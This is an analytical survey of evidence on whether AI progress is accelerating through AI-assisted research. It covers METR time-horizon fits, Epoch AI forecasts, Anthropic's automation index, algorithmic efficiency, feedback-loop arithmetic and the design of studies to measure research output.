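METR measured later models on the new suite, so their horizons cannot be compared directly with the old ceiling. Even GPT-5, one of the models used to fit the curve, exceeds that ceiling on the new suite, with a horizon of 214 minutes. A generous adjustment is to raise the ceiling by 55%, the largest upward revision that METR reported for any model. This gives a ceiling of about 320 minutes, equal to Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite.

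Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 719 minutes, more than twice the adjusted ceiling of near 320 minutes. The lower end of its interval is 5 hours, and dropping the published tasks and correcting for noise in task lengths reduces the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is close to the ceiling. Even so, the ceiling could hold only if most of the errors lay in one direction. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The single logistic curve has very probably failed. These results are weaker evidence against the two-technology model, which predicted that growth would continue into mid-2026, but the exponential progress that METR reported in November counts against it too.

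### Four shapes that fit the same record

Ruling out one ceiling doesn't show that growth is exponential or accelerating. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested several growth-curve shapes with one statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together. METR treats tasks of equal length as equally hard, but Moss let their difficulty vary.

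Moss then modelled ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, and in this fit it doubled every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate. The four shapes fitted about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores were within about 6 points of one another, and their predicted probabilities of success were almost equally accurate.

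Most of the data concern how models perform on particular tasks, and each growth curve has only one data point per model. A gap of 6 points is therefore less decisive than it might look by the usual rules for independent observations. The table gives Moss's average dates for two thresholds at a 50% success rate.

| Shape | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% range for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
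| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold 10 months apart and the second two and a half years apart. The saturating curve almost never reaches either. Moss warns that the ranges are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

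Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The Bayesian analysis began with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible date before seeing the data, and the data left it essentially unchanged. A singularity date taken from this record would therefore reflect the analyst's assumptions.

METR staff replied that the record goes back to 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. They expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best over the whole period. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the gap between the scores shrank to about 3 points. The longer record also had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss hadn't tried two straight lines with a break between them, which Epoch AI tested next.

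The replies corrected a separate claim, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss acknowledged misdescribing METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had not separated the large errors in estimated task lengths from real differences in difficulty.

### Forecasting six months ahead

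*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, used an expanding-window test to compare the forecasts of eight curves on each of four measures. Epoch AI decided in advance that its main score would be the forecast error over the six months after each cut-off date.

| Measure | First forecast made from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Accelerated |
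| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | January 2024 | Accelerated |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Accelerated |
| Index of WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | January 2025 | No acceleration |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on an arbitrary scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year.

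The eight candidate curves ranged from one straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity date. On the three measures that accelerated, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Two lines with constant slopes describe a structural break, which doesn't require feedback. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI tested how robust the rankings were by dropping single observations, or blocks of them, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. It concluded that the data could not establish a precise growth rate.

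The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, that September. The test shows only that the model forecasts well once an analyst knows about the break. The next break may be as hard to foresee as this one was.

WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The acceleration may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

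### How long an unexplained trend should last

If curve fitting cannot find the ceiling, a forecaster might use the trend's age instead. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that the median guess for a trend nobody understands should be that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expects about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

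The calculation assumes that a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. For T = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The same formula gives a 95% range of about nine weeks to 273 years for the trend's remaining life. The calculation is a reasonable objection to anyone who is confident that a plateau is imminent, but the range is so wide that it is of very little use as a forecast.

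The rule has a mixed record on earlier trends. Solar forecasters repeatedly expected yearly additions to level off soon, and the rule would have given them better forecasts. It would have done worse on world population. In 1960, the population's accelerating growth fitted a hyperbola going back to about 1600, so the rule would have given only a 4% chance of a change within 15 years, but the growth rate fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s. This shows that relying on a trend's age can mislead when its causes are already changing, although one unlikely outcome doesn't refute a rule about probabilities.

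Alexander's rule measures a trend's age from the last change in its shape, so the answer for AI depends on what counts as the trend. If AI has been improving in broadly the same way since 2019, the trend was seven years old in May 2026. If the relevant trend is the faster progress that began with o1-preview, it was only 20 months old, and the chance of a change within two years rises to about 55%. The rule doesn't indicate whether the change would be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

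Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance and says that understanding the process is better. Some constraints on AI are already known. For example, if spending on computing power took 1% of world output and doubled every year, it would exceed all of world output in under seven years. Alexander thinks anyone who forecasts a plateau should either model the causes or explain why the default doesn't apply. Ge and colleagues proposed a cause but could not determine the ceiling's height from the data.

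### Faster progress and rising spending

Acceleration in capability is evidence of feedback only if other causes cannot explain it. Suppose a model's time horizon rises as a fixed power of its training compute, and AI contributes nothing to research. If training compute doubles every year at first and every six months later, the horizon's doubling time also halves. An analyst who plotted growth rate against level would still find a positive B.

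The shift to reasoning models may have worked partly this way. Epoch AI notes that companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, at about the same time as they increased the computing power used to produce answers. A company that moves reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget increases that input 50-fold, on top of any growth in the budget. It cannot repeat that increase, so progress could be fast during the shift and slow down afterwards even if there is no ceiling on what AI can do.

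Rising spending can be part of a feedback loop. If better models earn more revenue and the revenue pays for more research, capability raises its own growth rate even if people do all the research. If investors provide the money because they expect future profits, the link to current capability is much weaker. The series of horizons or ECI scores looks the same in both cases.

The most direct attempt to separate these causes is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a benchmark index that Anthropic uses rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called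 that share very uncertain.

Ruling out faster growth in computing power removes one explanation for accelerating capability, but steady growth in computing power can also speed up research. If a company triples the computing power for its experiments every year, and the rate of new discoveries scales with the 0.3 power of that amount, the rate rises 39% a year until ideas get harder to find. To separate this effect from that of AI assistants, researchers need records of research inputs as well as capability scores.

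The result also depends on which models the study included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that identifies the study's index as the ECI, says the public models alone could be read as one jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that reading harder to defend. But if a series that mixes the two groups dates older models by their public release and the newest by when the company finished them, recent progress will look faster than it was.

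METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders cannot assess these possibilities because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The study is still better evidence of feedback than a bend in a public capability series, since METR examined how the company did its research, but its conclusion depends more on METR's judgement than on data that others can refit.

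## What existing records of AI research can show

AI companies have begun to publish records of how much effort goes into their research and how much of it AI supplies. Older records of science show that such figures can easily mislead.

### A plateau in science that did not arrive

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that scientific output would grow exponentially at first and then level off, because the people and money available for research are limited. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz tested this on the cumulative number of publications in four databases. The longest series starts in 1670, and all four end in 2018. The table gives the BIC scores of three of their models (lower is better).

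| Model | All publications | Life sciences | Physical and technical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential curve | 2,019 | 2,693 | 3,346 |
| One logistic curve | 2,206 | 2,724 | 3,331 |
| Four exponential segments | −550 | −316 | 76 |

Bornmann and colleagues rejected logistic growth because the exponential curve fitted better, although the logistic curve fitted better in the physical and technical sciences. A model with four exponential segments fitted far better than either. Total publications grew by 2.9% a year until about 1810, 5.6% until 1881, 3.8% until 1952 and 5.1% since then. The rate rose, fell and rose again, which matches neither an approaching ceiling nor steady feedback.

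They fitted the logistic curve only to the whole record, so they didn't test whether growth had begun to saturate in the last few decades. They also assumed independent errors because R² exceeded 0.99, but cumulative series nearly always have a high R², whether or not their errors are independent. Before 1805, three of the four series consist entirely of statistical estimates for years their databases don't cover. Still, the total grew by 5.1% a year between 1963 and 2018, or about 15-fold overall, so any ceiling was a long way off when Price wrote.

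In an earlier analysis, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) found a pattern closer to accelerating feedback. The growth rate roughly tripled from each of three phases to the next, rising from under 1% a year before the middle of the 18th century to 8 or 9% in recent decades. They counted the works cited in later papers by the year each work was published. Because researchers mostly cite recent work, this method undercounts older work and makes growth look faster.

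Even a perfect count of papers would measure activity rather than progress. Bornmann and colleagues cite evidence that, after adjusting for co-authors, the average scientist publishes no more papers than scientists did a century ago. The number of publications has therefore grown mainly because there are more scientists. This means a count of papers follows research effort (R in the idea production function) more closely than technology (A). It can also miss effort when research is secret. Publications dipped during the Second World War while scientists worked on secret military projects, and AI companies now keep much of their best research secret.

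### Shares of code and research tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks also cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. Benchmarks can show how quickly AI systems improve at a task. In one test, the systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum.

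The most widely quoted evidence is the share of code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code, and six months later he put the share above 30%. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its programming tool Claude Code in early 2025. A headline in The Decoder puts the share at over 90%.

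Anthropic also reports that code output per person has risen eightfold. AI's share of the company's code is 80% in one report and 90% in another, and at that level of output the difference determines whether people are writing more code than before or less. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now delivers 800. If AI writes 80% of them, the engineer writes 160 lines, but if AI writes 90%, the engineer writes 80.

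Like the share of Iowa's corn acreage planted with hybrids, the share of code written by AI must level off by 100%, so a plateau would not be evidence that research was slowing. A high share doesn't mean that research is fast, either. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a project and AI reduces that to zero, the project still takes 60% as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

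Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, covers research tasks as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes tasks where Claude does large portions under close direction, and none was at AL5.

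According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it sampled from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task and what AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level.

The jump in the AL4 share to 26% could come from steady improvement. If Claude becomes gradually more independent at every task, few tasks reach AL4 at first, and then many reach it at about the same time. On the log-odds scale, where a logistic curve is a straight line, the share rose by at least 3.5 in six months. The same rise again would take it to about 92%, after which it could hardly rise further.

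The sample may also exaggerate the change. When Claude makes one kind of task easier, staff are likely to do more of it, so a sample from July 2026 will contain more work that suits Claude than one from a year earlier. The ratings depend on a Claude model's judgement, and a new version might judge differently. The index covers only about a year, because Anthropic's chart starts in August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Above all, the index records who did the work, not whether the work went faster.

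### What OpenAI spends and what its models complete

Spending has no upper limit and has a natural unit. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of daily AI spending for the company's median researcher. Spending was close to zero in February 2026, about $50 in April and $150 in June. After a pause in July, it climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the late rise began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

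The chart measures an input. OpenAI might spend four times as much per researcher because the models had become four times as useful, or because the company had relaxed its limits on their use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that OpenAI also reported a 100-fold increase, over six months, in the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and that small base partly explains the large multiple.

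OpenAI's tests on its own research tasks are better evidence than a share of code. They come closer to measuring output, and the tasks resemble the work that would have to speed up for AI research to accelerate itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Ramez Naam's reading of the tests suggests much slower progress than METR's chart, and he concludes that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. But the slow stretch he describes lasted from June to October 2026, and four months is too short to tell a plateau from a pause between models.

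### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the closest thing to a measure of technology in AI research. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of its growth, from Anson Ho and from teams led by Ho, Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill. The last column shows how much efficiency would grow in three years at each rate.

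| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Computing power still needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors (2025), small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 30% |
| Gundlach and co-authors (2025), largest models | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 6% |
| Ho and co-authors (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 4% |
| Whitfill and co-authors (2025) | All of training | 3.5-fold | 2% |
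| Ho (2026) | All of training | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and reason, so an estimate that covers them can include gains that one that covers only pretraining leaves out.

All of these estimates are also residuals, like total factor productivity (TFP). An analyst measures how much capability has improved, subtracts the part that extra computing power should explain, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. Companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024. If a new model used twice as much computing power as the analyst assumed, an estimated sixfold gain in efficiency was really threefold.

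The gap between small and large models raises a harder problem. The standard method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at any scale. Gundlach's team found that recent algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. Part of the measured efficiency gain would then vanish if companies stopped building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

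capability = min(A, T)·T

where T is training computing power. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in A add nothing until T grows.

Each estimate in the table is an average rate for some period. To detect feedback, an analyst would need to know whether the rate itself is rising, and estimates that vary from 1.5-fold to 10-fold are far too rough for that.

### The returns to software research

In the idea production function, technology (A) accelerates when research effort rises in proportion to A and λ is larger than β. For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency. If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency were equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers, software progress would speed up by itself whenever λ/β was above 1.

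This ratio is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates,

λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. They estimate growth in research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort also triples every year. The ratio of the two log growth rates is therefore ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

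With the same growth in effort, other estimates of efficiency in the table would give values of λ/β from 0.4 to 2.1, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the ratio is above or below 1. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the American economy.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, β is above zero, which makes self-sustaining acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.8, for example, λ/β is still 1.6.

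### Is the feedback strong enough?

The ratio would settle the matter only if AI already did all the research. People still do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues multiplied λ/β by two further quantities, using the ECI to measure capability. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

(λ/β)·u·c > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, including the help the better AI provides. c is the number of ECI points a model gains when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1, which is a 2.7-fold improvement.

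They estimated c by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, and got about 6.5. This again assumes that a gain in efficiency raises the score as much as the same gain in computing power. With λ/β at 1, u must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, one more ECI point leads to 15% more research effort, which raises efficiency by 15%. That adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so researchers who switched from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to become about 15% more productive.

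There is almost no direct evidence on u. Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point contributed ln(4)/16, or about 9%. This is below the 15% needed for the feedback to sustain itself over that period.

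The strength of the feedback loop is the product of the three numbers, 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. One extra point of capability leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of 2.3 including the original point. Under this model, feedback can more than double the pace of AI progress without becoming self-sustaining. The growth rate would rise for a while and then settle at a higher level.

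Different inputs change the result considerably:

| Assumption changed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency improves 10-fold a year | 1.2 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| u estimated from spending, with a tenth of research spending on running AI | 0.1–0.2 |

Ho's 10-fold estimate of efficiency growth would reverse the conclusion, as would any estimate above about sevenfold if research effort still tripled every year. But the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Productivity gains on human tasks also overstate the gain in research effort, because part of that effort is computing power.

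The last row uses another method from the same paper. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much research depends on it. One more ECI point appears to help research about as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of spending used to run them gives u. Nobody outside the companies knows that share, which would have to be at least half for u to reach 15%.

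With a share of one tenth, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also says the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The agreement doesn't make the figure reliable, because the one-tenth share is only an illustration and the estimate of what a point is worth combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models.

The 9% average is also consistent with a recent rise. Suppose the first 12 of the 16 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last four would have added about 17% each, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them describe the calculation as "very loose"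 and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The dispute over computing power

Researchers test an idea for a new algorithm by training models with it, which requires chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of the models it released. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

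How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments, which Nordhaus's results also depended on. If it is well above 1, more or better researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon add very little. If it is exactly 1 and labour has an exponent of one third, eight times as many researchers produce twice as much research.

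In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from changes in their relative cost, but the results were inconclusive. Recent data are of little help because staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year.

Experiments may also have to get larger. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. If a company's stock of chips grows at the world's rate and only full-scale experiments are informative, the number it can run falls by between a sixth and a third each year. This limit doesn't apply if small experiments are informative enough.

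Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason to doubt that algorithms will always need larger training runs. Companies have had ever more chips and therefore little incentive to look for methods that work well at small scale. AI researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might find such methods. More capable AI can also earn revenue that pays for more chips, but this loop is slower than one through software alone, and investors still provide most of the money.

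Even with plenty of chips, AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Progress is fast while AI is improving the first process, but then depends on the process that AI hasn't improved.

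METR found a small example of a plateau in a contest to speed up the training of a simple language model. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but almost stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it does show why early successes shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line.

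### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. The two statements differ less than they seem to, because METR's study of Anthropic put the pace at 1.9 times its earlier level, and a small change in the data could put that figure above or below 2.

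That estimate comes from Anthropic's internal capability index, which Noahpinion distinguishes from the public ECI. After METR published the study, several forecasters predicted earlier dates for advanced AI than they had before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting, and asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

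Woodhouse concludes that a doubled pace would largely meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. But it would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a feedback loop with a strength of about 0.47 eventually makes progress 1.9 times as fast, and the pace then stops rising. A loop with a strength above 1 would also reach 1.9 times the original pace, but the pace would keep rising. Even a perfectly accurate comparison between one earlier and one later period cannot distinguish the two loops.

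The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks its curves are unlikely to turn out S-shaped because it has seen no flattening so far. But the lack of flattening rules out only a nearby ceiling.

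## Data and design for a test on AI research output

No existing record measures AI research output and all the main research inputs over the same period with fixed definitions. A company could start such a record now. But output and inputs usually rise together, so the company would also need to vary some inputs deliberately to find out which caused the growth in output.

### What to record

The best candidate measure of output is the reduction in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Unlike a test score, computing power is a physical quantity with a meaningful growth rate. Each quarter, the company would use its current methods to train a model to a fixed score on a sealed set of tests, and record the computing power used. If that amount falls from 100 units to 76 in one quarter, efficiency has risen by 32%, and at that rate it would triple in a year.

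*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this measure as one of 14 for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The paper warns that the measure can miss a ceiling. For example, reaching 50% on a test could get cheaper every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%. The company should therefore also record the best score it can reach.

Efficiency needs to be measured at more than one scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A company that tested its methods only on small models would miss much of an improvement like this.

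A fixed target also becomes too easy over time. The company can add a harder target each year and measure both for several quarters before dropping the old one. If the two targets give different growth rates during the overlap, the result depends on the choice of target, and the company should report both rates.

| What to record | How | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Research output | Computing power needed to reach fixed scores, at two or more scales | An arbitrary scale determines whether growth accelerates |
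| Human research hours | Hours by task, including time spent reviewing AI's work | Progress from hiring looks like feedback from AI |
| AI research work | Computing power used to run AI for research, with the model version | Analysts rely on shares of code or tasks, which level off by 100% |
| Experimental computing power | Amount used for trial runs, by size of run | A shortage of chips looks like a shortage of ideas |
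| Training computing power | Amount used for each finished model | Gains from larger models look like better methods |
| Spending | Amount and price of each input, and whether revenue or investors paid for it | Investors' money looks like capability paying for its own improvement |
| Models and trial runs | Completion dates, including unreleased models and failures | Selective releases change the apparent pace |

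Cunningham and colleagues list data that they want companies to share and think companies could feasibly provide, including many of the same inputs. The staff numbers available now don't separate researchers from other employees. To measure research hours, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI's work. This would raise privacy concerns and miss time spent thinking away from the screen.

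Spending must be adjusted for prices before it can measure research effort. Suppose a company splits its research budget equally between staff and computing, and the budget grows 2.5-fold in a year. If pay rises by 10% and the price of computing falls by 30%, average input prices fall by about 12%, so research effort has grown about 2.8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research, so companies would have to build their own.

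Monthly records help date changes and catch errors, even if the main analysis is quarterly. When the company changes a definition, or the AI model that sorts its tasks, it should also apply the new version to a sample of old records. Otherwise a change in measurement could look like a change in growth.

### How many readings a test needs

The feedback exponent B is the slope in

ln(growth rate) = constant + B·ln(level) + error

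Its standard error is σ/(S·√N), where σ is the noise in each logged growth rate, S is the standard deviation of the logged levels and N is the number of independent readings. For an 80% chance of detecting B at the usual 5% significance level, B has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance and 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. Solving for N gives

N = (2.8·σ / (B·S))²

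Suppose that efficiency rises 16-fold during the study. The logarithm of 16 is 2.77, and values spread evenly over a range have a standard deviation of the range divided by √12, so S is 0.80. With 30% noise in each growth rate and a B of 0.3,

N = (2.8 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.80))² = 3.5² ≈ 12.3

The study therefore needs about 13 readings. The next table shows how quickly this number rises under less favourable conditions.

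| B to detect | Noise in each growth rate | Rise in output during the study | Independent readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 16-fold | 13 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 16-fold | 49 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 4-fold | 49 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 16-fold | 110 |

If efficiency triples every year, it takes two and a half years to rise 16-fold, so 13 readings would be about ten weeks apart. Measuring more often wouldn't shorten the study if the noise comes from shocks with lasting effects. Splitting each interval into three divides the growth per interval by three but the typical shock by only √3, so the noise rises from 30% to 52% of the growth per interval, which exactly cancels the benefit of having 39 readings instead of 13.

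The study also needs more readings if errors persist from one reading to the next. If neighbouring errors in the growth rates have a correlation of 0.5, 13 readings give only about as much information as four independent ones, and the study needs about 39. If B is zero, an analyst who ignored the correlation would report a significant slope about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

Errors shared by the level and the growth rate are harder to fix, because extra readings don't average them away. If the company overestimates efficiency in March, the estimated March level is too high and measured growth from March to June is too low. This makes the plot slope downwards even if true growth is steady, which looks like an approaching ceiling. In the example, where efficiency grows by about 24% between readings, independent errors of 10% in the level would make the estimate of B about 0.07 too low, a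 quarter of the feedback the study is designed to detect.

Errors of that size would also make about one growth rate in 15 negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Dropping those rates would remove the slowest periods and bias the result. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the growth equation directly to the levels, with a separate term for measurement error. If all the growth rates are positive, the analyst can handle the shared error more simply by pairing each rate with the level from one reading earlier, whose error doesn't enter the growth calculation.

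### Separating feedback from rising inputs

Adding research effort to the regression should in principle help show why growth accelerated, but efficiency and effort tend to rise together. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.98, separating their effects takes about 25 times as many readings as it would if they were uncorrelated, or more than 300 instead of 13.

Experiments can break this correlation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

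The simplest experiment is to give AI tools to some researchers at random and compare their output with the others'. But it is getting harder to find people willing to work without AI. A METR trial with data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR (2026) reports that it began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made the estimated speed-up too low, and METR considers the result unreliable.

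A company could instead let everyone use AI and randomise which model they get. This would also measure the extra research effort from one more ECI point, which Cunningham and colleagues need for their calculation but have only estimated, very roughly, at 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration requires 15%.

The two models should be several ECI points apart. If the time to complete a task typically varies by a factor of 2.2 for reasons unrelated to AI, distinguishing 15% from 9% with 80% power would take about 2,200 tasks in each group for models one point apart, but only about 140 for models four points apart. Faster tasks don't necessarily mean faster research, so the company should also give whole teams different models and measure how much computing power each team's methods save. Assigning models by team also makes people with the better model less likely to help colleagues in the other group.

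A second experiment would vary staff and computing power separately, to test whether a shortage of chips would hold back a large number of AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, shows why existing data cannot settle this. In their main model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, but when they allow for experiments that must grow with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips.

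The next table shows the results an experiment should produce at three elasticities, assuming staff and computing power initially matter equally and computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the staff | Research effort with eight times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 4.1 times |

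The last two rows are hard to tell apart when the staff doubles, but all three can be told apart when it grows eightfold. A company could not easily give a randomly chosen team eight times as many people, but it could give the team eight times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour this way as a cheaper substitute for human labour. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses rather than measurements, and would cover only doublings.

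### A company that doubled its code output

When a company can't randomise, it can compare people or teams that start using AI at different times. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit for checking and the company then adds to its shared code.

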